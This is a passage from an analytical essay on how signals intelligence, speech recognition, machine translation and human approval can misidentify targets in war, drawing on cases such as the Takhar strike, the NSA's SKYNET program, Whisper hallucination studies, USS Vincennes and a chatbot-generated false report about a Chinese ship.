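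ISAF stood by the strike and called the information behind it "extremely accurate" in DVIDS's *Assessment of civilian casualties in Takhar complete*, a military news release. It said that intelligence had followed Amin's car along remote roads, that passengers carried weapons, and that the aircraft's video showed no campaign material on the outside of the vehicle. The information may well have been accurate about the phone. The unit told Clark that it was targeting telephones, not a name, and that the technical evidence that the two men were the same person was irrefutable. But further tracking could only confirm where the SIM card was, so it could not reveal that the analysts had recorded the wrong man as its user.

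The strongest evidence against ISAF is that Amin was alive. Michael Semple, a researcher at Harvard, interviewed him in Pakistan. *Pretty Unreal* (Foust, 2011) quotes the network's explanation that it checked his identity by comparing what he said about himself with the biography the Special Forces had given Clark and with two other independent sources. Amin also said that he and Amanullah had spoken by phone two days before the strike. As a Taliban commander, he had reason to embarrass ISAF, so his claim about the call deserves some caution, but his survival does not depend on his honesty.

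Witnesses and officials disagreed with ISAF about the other victims too. The Independent's *Intelligence failures 'led to deaths of Afghan civilians'* reports that villagers, the Afghan government and Western researchers believed the strike killed ten civilians. Frontline's *A "Kill/Capture" Mission Challenged* (2011) gives the number as eight. Clark asked American military lawyers whether the unit had assumed people were combatants merely because they were near a listed target. Nobody had identified most of the men in the convoy from a phone or by any other means.

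The Independent reports that watching election coverage on television or talking to local people would have exposed the mistake. Officers who used Lavender likewise described strikes on relatives who had been given a militant's phone. In both cases the army's equipment could find the right device and still lead to the wrong person, so a precise location is little evidence that a strike is justified.

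### How often a flag is right

Armies can also look for unknown fighters by the way they use their handsets. Here too, as in the comparison of handsets with radars, many flags are false when few of the emitters are hostile. Suppose 1,000 handsets are active around the village and 20 belong to fighters. The software flags 95 per cent of the fighters' handsets and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the others:

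- true flags: 0.95 × 20 = 19
- false flags: 0.02 × 980 = 19.6, or about 20
- chance that a flag is right: 19 ÷ (19 + 19.6) = 0.49

So a flag is right about 49 per cent of the time, even though the software recognises 95 per cent of fighters and 98 per cent of civilians. In a district where 200 of the 1,000 handsets belong to fighters, 190 flags would be right and 16 wrong, or 92 per cent right. Where only two do, fewer than one flag in ten would be right. The same software can therefore be fairly reliable on a front line and become useless when a commander moves it to a market town.

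Finding more of the fighters barely helps, because even if the software caught all 20, only about half of its flags would be right. For 95 per cent of them to be right, it would have to flag no more than about one civilian in 1,000, instead of one in 50. Even verifying such a rate is hard, because testers need thousands of handsets whose users they know to be civilians.

### SKYNET

The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015) reproduces leaked slides, dated June 2012, in which the National Security Agency (NSA), the main American signals intelligence service, described a search for al-Qaeda's couriers in Pakistan. The NSA searched the location and usage records of about 55 million phone identifiers for patterns that resembled the couriers', rather than following calls outward from known suspects.

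The NSA had only seven pairs of couriers' phone numbers and SIM cards to learn from. It held back one pair at a time, trained a program on the other six and on 100,000 randomly chosen Pakistani phones, and checked whether the program could find the pair it had held back. The agency assumed that none of the random phones belonged to couriers. With the threshold set so that the program missed half the couriers, it wrongly flagged 0.18 per cent of the other phones. The NSA then added numbers from intelligence reports that contained the word "courier", and the false-alarm rate fell to 0.008 per cent.

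Popular Science's *Can The NSA’s Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* pointed out that, at a rate of 0.18 per cent, the program would wrongly flag 99,000 of 55 million people. At the lower rate, it would wrongly flag 4,400. If Pakistan had 1,000 couriers, which is a generous assumption, the program would find 500 of them, so about one flag in 200 would be right at the first rate and one in ten at the second.

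The lower rate also calls for some caution. Of the phones in the intelligence reports, the NSA kept only those with "interesting" travel patterns, so the new examples partly reflected what its analysts already expected of a courier. The new examples also made performance slightly worse on another measure in the NSA's results, which is based on how near the top of its list a program places the couriers it is looking for.

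Nextgov's *Did NSA’s Terrorist-Hunting SKYNET Computer Target Innocents?* (2016) quotes a harsher criticism from Patrick Ball, a data scientist at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, who said the NSA's assessment would be worthless if the agency had trained and tested the program on the same records. The slides describe holding each pair back from training, which answers that objection. But Ball was right that there were very few known terrorists to learn from. With seven examples, the threshold that catches half of them depends on the scores of three or four phones.

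The NSA found the results somewhat encouraging. Of the 500 highest-scoring phones, 21 belonged to people already under surveillance, when chance would have produced fewer than one. But the NSA thought one of the high-scoring phones probably belonged to Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's longtime bureau chief in Islamabad. The slides list him as a member of al-Qaeda, which he has "absolutely" denied, according to SPYSCAPE's *SKYNET*. A reporter who covers militants may travel much as their couriers do, so the program could correctly detect that his phone moved like a courier's without showing why.

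The dispute over SKYNET is about what the NSA did with the list. Ars Technica suggested that the program could have picked targets for drone strikes, hundreds of which the United States had carried out in Pakistan. Nextgov noted that it might equally have been used to monitor suspects' travel. Popular Science noted that nobody outside the NSA knew whether the agency had refined the program or dropped it. A related lawsuit ended without an answer because the government invoked state secrets. The public evidence therefore does not show that SKYNET led to any deaths, and the figure of 99,000 refers to possible false alarms, not deaths. The NSA called its results preliminary. The program may have been useful for choosing 500 phones for analysts to examine, but its flags could not justify an attack.

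### When a second source helps

The usual remedy for a doubtful flag is to look for confirmation. In the example with 1,000 handsets, suppose a second source has the same error rates as the first, and the army acts only if both agree.

| The second source's errors | Fighters flagged by both | Civilians flagged by both | Chance that a double flag is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent of the first's | 18 | 0.4 | 98% |
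| Include half of the first's false alarms | 18 | 9.8 | 65% |
| Identical to the first's | 19 | 19.6 | 49% |

A fully independent second source almost removes the risk of identifying the wrong person, while one that repeats the first source's mistakes only makes an army more confident. Pairs of sources usually fall somewhere in between, and an army can judge them by asking what single mistake would make both wrong. For example, if a man has lent his SIM card to his cousin, two receivers, a phone company's records and a program that maps contacts will all point to the wrong man.

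Zaidan's file has the same weakness. Privacy SOS quotes The Intercept's finding that the American government had put him on a watch list of suspected terrorists. An analyst who saw the SKYNET score and the watch-list entry might have counted them as two reasons for suspicion, though his work, which took him to militants, could explain both.

Human sources may not be independent or reliable either. In al-Mansur, an informant reportedly confirmed the phone intercept and was wrong. After a strike on a family home in another district of Baghdad, a relative told Human Rights Watch that a jealous rival might have reported the family as connected with Saddam. The relative was guessing, but informants can deliberately give false information. The Pentagon said the strike was aimed at Saddam's half-brother and that poor communications security had given him away, so this family may have died because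 of another bad phone intercept.

A second source also has to bear on the inference in doubt. A second direction finder can confirm that the village handset is among the houses, but not who is holding it. A camera may show a man with the handset at his ear without showing whether he is a fighter. If it shows him watching the bridge beside a mortar, it also supports the inference that he is a fighter, and its errors are mostly independent of the radio's. The person watching the video should describe what is there before anyone mentions the intercept, because someone who has just read "Send it now" is more likely to mistake a length of pipe for a mortar tube.

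### False signals

All these calculations assume that errors are accidental. An enemy can also cause them on purpose and choose which inference to attack. A decoy transmitter left in an empty house suggests that an observer is there. If the enemy records an observer's real traffic and replays it from a different place, the listener hears the observer's real voice and words, but at the wrong time. Fighters can pass their handsets to other people, so that the listener identifies the device and its position correctly but not the person. Software that imitates a person's voice from recordings defeats an analyst or program that identifies speakers by voice. The law of war permits some of these tricks and forbids others.

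Iraq's leaders may have used the first or third of these methods. Human Rights Watch thought they might have been deceiving American intelligence, since it was widely known that the United States tracked Thuraya phones. In early April 2003 the American command told its troops to stop using the phones because the service might be compromised. Human Rights Watch found no proof of deception, and the strikes could have failed for other reasons.

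False signals are most dangerous when the enemy also controls the source that would expose them. Before the Normandy landings in 1944, Allied radio operators in England simulated the traffic of a largely fictitious army group to suggest an invasion near Calais. German intelligence could check this traffic against reports from its agents in Britain, but British officers controlled those agents too, so the reports agreed with it. Historians disagree about how much the radio traffic contributed to the deception, but to a German analyst the agents' reports would have looked like corroboration.

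Errors that the enemy causes deliberately also make test results less useful. If the enemy adds ten decoys to the 1,000 handsets and the software flags all ten, the chance that a flag is right drops from 49 to 39 per cent. The makers' tests would not have predicted this, because nobody was trying to fool the software when the makers recorded the data. An enemy that has worked out which words trigger a strike might use them to make the army waste munitions or kill a family in front of a camera.

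Software can detect some radio deception. It can flag two voice transmissions that are exactly identical, which no live speaker could produce, or a supposed headquarters that never moves and never receives a reply. These checks work poorly when an observer has paid a villager to carry a real handset to the next house.

The harm a false message can do depends on what the army lets the system do. If the message points the camera at an empty house, the army loses a minute of surveillance. But even a warning can endanger the patrol, because an enemy who knows that soldiers take cover at every alert can play one old recording to keep them on the bridge.

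## Whether a machine understands what it overhears

An officer may know which handset transmitted, where it was and who was holding it, and still approve an innocent man's death because the software got his words wrong. Suppose the villager told his cousin, "They are on the bridge, do not send it now," because he had seen the soldiers and wanted the van to stay away until they had crossed. If the software drops "do not", the officer's screen shows "They are on the bridge. Send it now," which looks like an order to fire.

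### From sound to summary

Several programs process the message before the officer sees it. The first removes radio noise, but it can treat a quick, quiet "not" under a burst of static as more static and turn it down. The result sounds cleaner than the original, so a listener has less reason to suspect that a word is missing.

The next step is speech recognition. Many modern recognisers write the transcript piece by piece, choosing each piece based on the sound and the words already written. The earlier words help in noise because they let the program favour common phrases, but they also let it fill gaps in the audio with plausible wording that hides them. For example, if the speaker says "do send it now", the recogniser may write "so send it now" because the original phrase is slightly odd.

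The translation program receives only this text, without the static. It can also lose information that the recogniser got right. For example, some languages mark "it" as masculine or feminine, which might have shown a listener whether the speaker could mean a van, but the English translation drops that distinction.

A large language model then condenses the night's traffic into a log. Its entry for this call might be "Observer reports troops on bridge, requests immediate fire," although the villager mentioned no observer, troops or fire. Someone who heard "do", a crackle and "send it now" would probably ask for a replay, but the log entry doesn't show that part of the call was unclear.

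An army can preserve some of the doubt about what was said. A recogniser can produce several possible transcripts with a probability for each, so the officer could see "do not send it now" as the second candidate, and software can link each log entry to its recording. *Sada-ASR* (Khaled, Abd-Elnaser and colleagues, 2026) describes an Arabic voice agent for customer service that its makers built as a chain of separate programs, partly because each intermediate result is text that somebody can check. A single model that turned sound directly into an English summary would avoid some errors that arise when one program passes its output to the next, but it would leave less intermediate text to check.

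### Counting wrong words

Engineers usually measure speech recognition by its word error rate:

word error rate = (S + D + I) ÷ N

S is the number of words the program replaced with wrong ones, D the number it left out, I the number it added, and N the number of words the speaker said. The villager said ten words (in English, for simplicity). Three possible transcripts show how little the rate reveals about meaning:

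| Transcript | Errors | Word error rate | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| They are on the bridge, do send it now | One word missing | 10% | Reversed |
| They are on the ridge, do not send it now | One word wrong | 10% | Soldiers in the wrong place |
| They're on the bridge, don't send it now | Two wrong, two missing | 40% | Unchanged |

Some scoring programs treat "don't" and "do not" as equal, but none of them counts a lost "not" as worse than a lost "the".

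An average over many messages also hides the badly transcribed ones. *Utilizing Multimodal Data for Edge Case Robust Call-sign Recognition and Understanding* (2024) reports that a leading recogniser had an average error rate of 26.8 per cent on recordings of live air traffic radio, but that 24 per cent of the transcripts had an error rate of at least 40 per cent, and 9 per cent had one above 60 per cent.

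Software that searches transcripts for orders to fire makes transcription errors more harmful, because it picks out the errors that look like orders. Real orders are rare, so even a recogniser that transcribes only one harmless message in 1,000 as an order could produce as many false alerts as true ones, as with the flagged handsets. A commander therefore needs to know how often the recogniser turns a harmless message into an order, which a word error rate doesn't measure.

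### Dialects, damaged signals and code

Arabic shows how much the results depend on who is speaking. Broadcasters and officials use Modern Standard Arabic, but people talk to their families in dialects. Three research teams published comparisons of Arabic speech recognisers in 2026. Khaled and colleagues, who work for the maker of Sada-ASR, compared it with 11 other systems on 120 hours of speech. Sullivan, Elmadany and colleagues, in *Arab Voices*, tested 14 openly available models on recordings from many existing collections. Ghahroodi, Madkoor and colleagues, in *Almieyar*, asked speakers of 17 dialects to describe pictures, so that no system could have been trained on the recordings. All three teams included Whisper large-v3, an older but widely used recogniser from OpenAI.

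| Speech | Test | Error rate of the best system | Error rate of Whisper large-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Arabic | Khaled and colleagues | 6% | 15% |
| Standard Arabic | Sullivan and colleagues | 10% | 16% |
| Lebanese | Khaled and colleagues | 23% | 45% |
| Levantine (Lebanese and its neighbours) | Sullivan and colleagues | 24% | 33% |
| Levantine | Ghahroodi and colleagues | 34% | 54% |
| Iraqi, with the Ahwazi dialect of Iran | Ghahroodi and colleagues | 28% | 48% |
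| Iraqi | Sullivan and colleagues | 71% | 120% |

An error rate can exceed 100 per cent because added words count as errors, and Whisper sometimes fails to stop producing text. The rates overstate the problem somewhat, since dialects have no standard spelling and a scorer may mark an acceptable spelling as wrong. But the same program did far worse on one set of Iraqi recordings than on another. Sullivan and colleagues' Iraqi sources include telephone conversations, in which people talk less carefully than when they describe a picture for researchers. An army could not rely on either figure to predict the error rate on its own intercepts.

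A vendor's overall score can mislead a buyer too. Sada-ASR's average error rate was 11.7 per cent, but standard Arabic made up 42 per cent of the test, and the rate on Lebanese speech was 25 per cent. Khaled and colleagues warn readers about this and report that Microsoft's system made fewer errors than theirs on Lebanese speech.

None of these teams set out to test military radio. The nearest comparison of people and machines comes from research on police and fire radios. *Conducting Mission-Critical Voice Experiments with Automated Speech Recognition and Crowdsourcing* (Janak, Dozier and colleagues, 2025) describes tests using a synthetic voice reading American number plates in the NATO alphabet ("Alfa, Bravo"), with bursts of errors added to the digital signal. Twenty-nine volunteers each heard 60 recordings once. Google's recogniser did worse than the volunteers under every condition.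 Whisper roughly matched them on the least damaged recordings but fell behind as the bursts grew longer. The team used software from around 2023, and newer systems may have closed some of the gap. But the volunteers had no special training, and engineers designed the NATO alphabet to survive bad radio, a protection the villager's sentence lacks.

Noise causes similar trouble. *Listen Like a Teacher* (2025) reports that, in tests in Arabic, French, Hindi and English, ordinary versions of Whisper became much less accurate when the noise was at least as strong as the speech. A modified version made fewer errors. Specialised training can also help a great deal. *Analyzing and Fine-Tuning Whisper Models for Multilingual Pilot Speech Transcription* (2025) cites a version of Whisper that reached an error rate of 1.17 per cent on simulated air traffic control. That result may not carry over to enemy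 communications, because controllers use a small set of fixed phrases and want everyone on the channel to understand them.

There appear to be no published error rates for Russian or Ukrainian combat radio, although Primer and Griselda have both transcribed Russian traffic. *Multimodal Evaluation of Russian-language Architectures* (2025) includes a test of whether models can extract a Russian speaker's intention from a recording. But its examples suit voice assistants, and people who ask an assistant for something, such as a restaurant, are not trying to hide their intentions.

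Soldiers often speak in code. Russian troops say "200" for a dead soldier and "300" for a wounded one, so a reader could see a correct literal translation of "we have two 300s" and not learn that two men are wounded. A glossary solves that problem until the enemy changes the code. Ordinary slang also causes errors. Al-Quds (2025), a Palestinian newspaper, relayed two Israeli officers' remarks that a military chatbot sometimes failed to recognise modern slang and words borrowed from English. Another officer said that colleagues who knew the dialects had to correct it. Unit 8200's use of intercepted conversations to train its own model may reduce such failures, but no model's training data will include a code word that two fighters agreed on this morning.

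### Words that nobody said

A speech recogniser can also write fluent sentences when nobody has spoken, which engineers call hallucination. *The Anatomy of an ASR Hallucination* (Sayed, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes this as one result of a failure in which the sound no longer adequately guides the text. The program then continues with whatever words are likely.

*Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) summarises the main measurements. In 2024 Koenecke and colleagues found unsupported content in about 1 per cent of Whisper transcripts, and roughly 38 per cent of those inventions were potentially harmful or misleading. Inventions were more common in recordings with long pauses or faint voices. In a later study, Whisper large-v3 produced text for 40.3 per cent of sounds that contained no speech. The later study may be more relevant to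 an army, because a receiver monitoring a channel all night picks up mostly static.

Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2026), in *HALAS*, ran seven speech recognisers on recordings of companies' earnings calls and had people check the transcripts of 3,611 short clips for invented words. Depending on the recogniser, between 21 and 44 per cent of the transcripts contained them. The team deliberately chose clips on which the recognisers disagreed, so these rates don't represent everyday use. But the team also found invented words in transcripts that were otherwise nearly correct, with error rates as low as 6.25 per cent.

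The words and phrases the recognisers most often invented included "thank you", "okay" and "yes". An extra "okay" hardly matters in an earnings call, but after somebody asks over the radio whether to fire, it is an order to fire. All seven recognisers shared 13 of their most frequent inventions, so an army that used a second recogniser as a check could not treat agreement on "okay" as independent confirmation.

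Engineers are trying to detect or prevent such inventions. The best detector that Barański and colleagues tested on Whisper examines the recogniser's internal state. It caught 59 per cent of the transcripts that contained inventions, and 54 per cent of its warnings were correct. *From Text Metrics to Model Internals* (2026) reports that features of the text alone are not enough for reliable detection. If the language model at the end of a pipeline receives only text, it therefore has little chance of spotting an invented sentence that fits the conversation.

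Engineers can also change how a recogniser works. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (2026) reports that adjusting Whisper's internal signals made it invent less text but also made it somewhat less accurate. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025) proposes a list of commonly invented phrases for software to remove. The list is useful for subtitles, but an army that deleted every "thank you" and "okay" would also delete some that people really said.

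### The Associated Press investigation

The most detailed public account of translation errors in a targeting process concerns Israel. In *Israel's use of Microsoft and OpenAI raises questions*, Mednick, Burke and Biesecker (2025) reported in February 2025 that by March 2024 the Israeli military was using the two companies' AI nearly 200 times as much as before the Hamas attack. Their report for the Associated Press drew on internal company data and interviews with six current and former members of the army, three of them reserve intelligence officers, and 14 current and former employees of technology companies.

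An intelligence officer told the reporters that the military used Microsoft's Azure cloud to transcribe and translate phone calls, texts and audio messages from mass surveillance. He could then search the text, for example for people giving each other directions, and compare the results with the military's own targeting systems to find locations.

One officer said he had seen targeting mistakes based on wrong machine translations from Arabic into Hebrew. In one case he described, the Arabic word for the grip on a grenade launcher's tube was also the word for "payment". The machine translation used the wrong meaning, and the person verifying it did not notice at first. The officer caught the error only because he happened to be there. He said it could have put people who were talking about payments on target lists.

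The Arabic word had both meanings, but the Hebrew translation kept only one. A checker who read only the Hebrew would have found a clear sentence about a weapon and no sign that the program had chosen between two meanings. To discover that, he would have had to return to the Arabic and ask what else the word could mean. The Associated Press reported that, for calls attached to a person's profile, listening to the original recording or seeing a translated transcript took an extra step.

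The officer also described an error involving text rather than speech. Several people's profiles contained a spreadsheet titled "finals" in Arabic, with at least 1,000 names. It listed students taking an exam in one area of Gaza, but the system had identified them as potential militants. The spreadsheet was the only incriminating evidence in the files, and the officer said the students could have been wrongly flagged if he had not caught the mistake.

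The Israeli military said that an Arabic-speaking officer must review any translated call or other intelligence used to identify a target. It also said that AI tools produced more targets faster "but not at the expense of accuracy". It declined to answer detailed questions about commercial AI.

The investigation does not show that a mistranslation killed anyone. The "payment" story comes from one anonymous officer, who said he caught the error. The company data showed heavy use of transcription and translation tools and of OpenAI's models, but did not identify which models. OpenAI has acknowledged that Whisper can invent text, including violent rhetoric, but there is no public evidence that it did so in an Israeli target file. In May 2025 Microsoft confirmed supplying language translation, as Biesecker, Burke and Mednick (2025) reported in *Microsoft says it provided AI to Israeli military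 for war*. The company said it had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to target or harm people in Gaza, but conceded that it could not see what customers did on their own servers.

### What the speaker meant

Even with a perfect translation, the officer would still have to work out what the speaker meant. In January 2010, when snow closed an airport in northern England, a traveller named Paul Chambers posted on Twitter that he would blow it "sky high" unless it reopened in time for his flight. Airport staff did not consider the threat credible, but they passed it on. A court convicted him, and the High Court did not quash the conviction until July 2012. Everyone involved read English, had the exact words, and had far more than four minutes to consider them.

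People in a war also joke, and many are angry. After an armoured column crushes his field, a farmer may tell his brother that he will kill the next soldier he sees, and then go back to work. A teenager may claim that he "got two of them at the bridge" to impress a friend, or because he is talking about a video game. Real fighters also exaggerate. If three of them each claim to have damaged the same vehicle, an analyst who believes them all will report three attacks.

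Sarcasm is easier to hear than to read. A villager furious with the fighters next door might say, "Wonderful, send another mortar, that will help." His tone might make his anger obvious, but a transcript would leave the tone out. Software can try to recover tone from the recording, and in 2021 the Israeli military described using AI to analyse the emotional tone of communications. The Associated Press reported that experts have found this technique can miss slang, jargon and nuance.

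The hardest messages to interpret may be those in which civilians talk about fighters, because the words can be both true and alarming. A frightened mother could tell her sister "They have put a mortar behind the school," and a fighter could use the same words to another fighter. A search for talk of weapons will find both calls. Where an army is most interested in such talk, everyone has reason to discuss where the fighters are, which roads they have mined and when the shelling will start.

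Current language models can often explain a joke or recognise sarcasm in a written conversation, so they do more than match words. But they usually lack the context of the conversation. The mother's sister knows that the mother has children at the school, while the model has only a transcript, perhaps with errors, and no information about who is speaking. A human linguist who hears the same eleven seconds also lacks that context, though she may recognise fear in the voice or a local expression.

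An army can use a model better by asking it for several explanations instead of one. For the villager's call, it could require the model to give the most plausible innocent reading and name the evidence that would distinguish it from the hostile one, such as an earlier call about a van or shells landing soon after each message. The officer would then at least know that a second reading exists.

It is also difficult to test whether a model has correctly identified a speaker's intention. Engineers can measure the accuracy of a transcript because they can establish what the speaker said, but they may never learn what he meant in an intercepted call, especially if the army has killed him. If they relied on analysts' opinions for the correct answers, a model would score well for agreeing with the analysts even when they were wrong.

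### Messages that no linguist would hear

Without imperfect software, often nobody would be listening at all. Suppose a brigade monitors 40 busy channels and has three linguists on duty, who can each follow one. If orders to fire are spread evenly across the channels, even perfect linguists would hear only 7.5 per cent of them. Software that covers every channel might detect 70 per cent, more than nine times as many. Its false alarms would sometimes send soldiers into cover needlessly, but most patrols would accept that.

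People have also made serious mistakes in interpreting intercepted messages. On 4 August 1964, two American destroyers in the Gulf of Tonkin reported that North Vietnamese boats were attacking them, and intercepted messages seemed to confirm their reports. President Lyndon Johnson ordered air strikes on North Vietnam. Robert Hanyok, a historian at the National Security Agency, later concluded that there had been no attack that night. The messages concerned a clash two days earlier and the recovery of damaged boats. American officials expected to read about an attack and interpreted the messages accordingly.

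People make mistakes too, but that does not make a machine's transcript good enough to kill on. Missed orders and invented orders also need different remedies. The brigade needs the software to reduce missed orders, because only wide coverage can do that. A linguist can check for an invented order by going back to the recording. The brigade would get more from its three linguists if they stopped following channels and listened to what the software had flagged. The village recording lasts eleven seconds and the munition takes four minutes to arrive, so a linguist who is free can play the recording several times, hear the "not" under the static, and tell the officer in time.

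## Whether human approval catches the errors

People who want an officer to approve every strike are relying on her to stop the wrong ones. The linguist's warning helps the villager only if the officer acts on it, and she has perhaps two minutes to choose between the linguist's reading and the software's.

The person who approves the AI's actions might miss its errors because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. She might also ignore a correct warning about a mortar because of algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice despite good reasons to trust it. Most research on these tendencies comes from outside the armed forces, but two recent experiments used a simple military task.

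### Advice about aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants learned to tell their own country's military aircraft from an adversary's by features such as wing and tail shape. They practised on five pictures, with feedback after each one. They then had seven or ten seconds to identify the aircraft in each of ten more pictures, with part of the aircraft hidden.

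After most answers, participants received a recommendation and could keep their answer or change it. The researchers presented the adviser as either an AI or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested and trained or still in training. They chose at random whether the advice was right.

Participants changed their answer in 23 per cent of the trials with advice. When the adviser was an AI, the rate depended on their background in AI, which the researchers measured with a short quiz and questions about experience and familiarity. People with the least background had a 20 per cent chance of switching. The chance rose to 25 per cent for people with a moderate background and fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it.

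Switching is sometimes right, as when someone who has misidentified an aircraft corrects the answer on the AI's advice. The curve therefore measures how much people relied on the AI, and only part of that reliance was automation bias. Among participants who had done badly during practice, the share of switches that corrected a mistake rather than introducing one was higher for those who knew more about AI, rising from about 50 to nearly 70 per cent.

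Whether people deferred more to an AI or to a human analyst depended on how the researchers described the adviser. The human changed more minds when described as well tested, but the AI changed more when described as still in training. An officer might therefore trust unfinished translation software more than a linguist who is still in training. Skill also mattered. People who had identified every practice picture correctly changed their answer on an AI's advice 18 per cent of the time, compared with more than 25 per cent for those who had got none right. An officer who does not speak the villager's language has no skill of her own with which to judge the translation.

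### Cadets at West Point

Members of the public do not decide whether to approve air strikes, so in *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) ran the same experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the academy that trains future US Army officers. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were aged 25 or under and had been to university.

The researchers counted mistakes only on the easier pictures, where participants could check the AI's advice against a guide. The public followed wrong advice in 9.0 per cent of trials and the cadets in 3.9 per cent. These figures look low partly because the total includes trials in which the AI was right. A statistical model that adjusted for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI predicted that, when the AI was wrong, 18.2 per cent of the public and 8.3 per cent of the cadets would switch to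 the wrong answer.

That is encouraging for anyone who wants officers to check software, but military training may not explain the whole difference. The cadets got 77 per cent of their practice answers right. The public got 52 per cent, barely better than guessing, and someone who is guessing has little reason to prefer his own answer to an adviser's. A gap remained after adjustment for practice scores, but the adjustment could not account for the kind of person who applies to West Point or for the timing of the surveys. The public took theirs in 2022, when few people had used a chatbot, and the cadets took theirs in 2025, when many had seen one give false answers. Kahn and colleagues think the delay is unimportant because identifying an aircraft requires no knowledge of AI, but deciding whether to believe an AI might require it.

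Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, which would mean that officers ignore many good warnings, but this figure is doubtful. The cadets' results cover 516 trials. With 236 cadets, five easier pictures each and AI advice on four-ninths of them, one would expect about 524 trials, including those in which the cadet and the AI agreed from the start. The closeness of the two numbers suggests that the results include those trials. If so, a cadet who was right, learned that the AI agreed and kept her answer would count as having rejected correct advice. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

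The cadets switched nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested as when it was described as still in training. Because the advice was right or wrong at random in both cases, this shows that the cadets trusted what the researchers had told them about the testing. It doesn't show that cadets match their trust to a system's quality, which is how Kahn and colleagues interpret it. An officer would likewise trust a manufacturer's assurance that its software had passed its tests, even if nobody had tested it on enemy combat radio.

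The participants in the experiment also had advantages that the officer in the village example lacks. They gave their own answer before they saw the AI's, so they had something to compare it with, while she sees the software's conclusion first. They could also look at the aircraft. On the harder pictures, where the researchers had completely hidden one of the identifying features, participants could not verify the advice, and Kahn and colleagues left those trials out when they counted mistakes. Someone who reads only an English translation is in that same position with every message.

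The experiment also did not test what happens when software raises no alarm and people relax, as a sentry might if the system missed a real order to fire. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation bias errors with software that was always highly accurate than with software whose accuracy varied. Better translation software could therefore make the officer less likely to catch the errors that remain. Long lists could have a similar effect. Participants in the experiment were asked to make ten identifications, whereas one officer described approving names from Lavender's long list in about 20 seconds each. Kahn and colleagues think that such accounts of hasty approval were probably wrong.

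### USS Vincennes

People also reject correct information from machines, though the best-known military example did not involve AI. On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. About seven minutes later, the ship shot the airliner down and killed all 290 people on board.

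Aircraft carry transponders, which answer a radio query with a code, and military transponders can send codes that civilian ones do not. The airliner was sending a civilian code, but a crew member reported a military one, which the Americans associated with Iran's F-14 fighters. The US Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, concluded that the military code had probably come from an aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas. The operator had pointed his equipment at the airport and had not moved its range setting as the airliner flew away, so he attributed another aircraft's code to the airliner.

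The crew then misread data that were correct. Several men reported that the aircraft was descending towards the ship, but the ship's recordings show it climbed the whole time. One of them looked for the flight in a list of airline schedules and missed it. The airliner did not answer radio warnings, most of which the Americans sent on a military frequency it could not receive. Fogarty's team thought stress and the expectation of an attack had led the crew to unconsciously distort what they saw.

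Kahn and colleagues present this as algorithm aversion. They say the ship's combat system, Aegis, correctly identified a civilian airliner and the crew rejected the result. The navy's findings support the narrower claim that Aegis recorded the right altitude and transponder code and the crew drew the wrong conclusion.

Captain Will Rogers, who commanded the ship, personally approved an attack on one particular aircraft, as specific authorisation requires. He took the decision seriously, but the reports that reached him were wrong and he had only a few minutes to question them, so his approval did not protect the passengers.

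Defenders of automation can fairly say that a program would not have confused climbing with descending. A simple alert that the altitude was rising might have saved the airliner, even if people still made the decision. But a fully automatic system would still have fired because of the misattributed signal if its designers had programmed it to treat a military code from an approaching aircraft as proof of hostility.

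The case only partly fits the third position, which blames the intelligence. Nobody had built a database of suspects, and the false report was minutes old. But the label "F-14" affected how the crew interpreted everything that followed, just as the label "order to fire" might affect how the officer hears the villager's recording.

### The Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, people caught an error with very little time to spare. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, 2026) describes an intelligence report that circulated across the US military during the war with Iran, according to which a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme.

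An analyst at US Special Operations Command had asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest, the list of its cargo. Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*, one of many articles relaying CNN's findings, says the chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence and misidentified the material on board. The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report, and sent it out. Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* points out that decision-makers are used to treating such documents as reliable.

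Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship* cites four sources who told CNN that the military had moved to intercept the ship. Two said that armed personnel were preparing to board it, and two said that aircraft were already in the air. Shortly before the operation was due to begin, officials examined the intelligence more closely and discovered that the analyst had used AI to produce it.

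All of these sources are anonymous, and neither the Pentagon nor the command in Hawaii where the intelligence originated answered CNN's questions. CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying or which chatbot the analyst had used. One source said that the report "almost started a war", which is a judgement about what China would have done. Nothing public suggests that the intercepts themselves were wrong. The chatbot apparently drew a false conclusion from them and from the public data, and the second use of AI made that conclusion look like finished work.

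Human review stopped this operation, and a system that acted on such reports without approval would have gone ahead. This is evidence for keeping a person between the intelligence and the attack. But the reviewers worked in favourable conditions, because a cargo ship is slow and a boarding party takes time to assemble. They had far longer than the four minutes the munition needs to reach the village.

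Other people had also let the report through before anyone stopped it. The analyst sent it out, and somebody ordered the aircraft into the air. TechRadar's *A chatbot wrongly identified a Chinese ship's cargo as nuclear materials* notes that there is no information on what checks the report went through before it reached the people preparing the operation. Nor has anyone explained why officials looked again when they did. Other armies could copy a required check if that was what exposed the mistake, but they couldn't rely on an officer happening to be curious.

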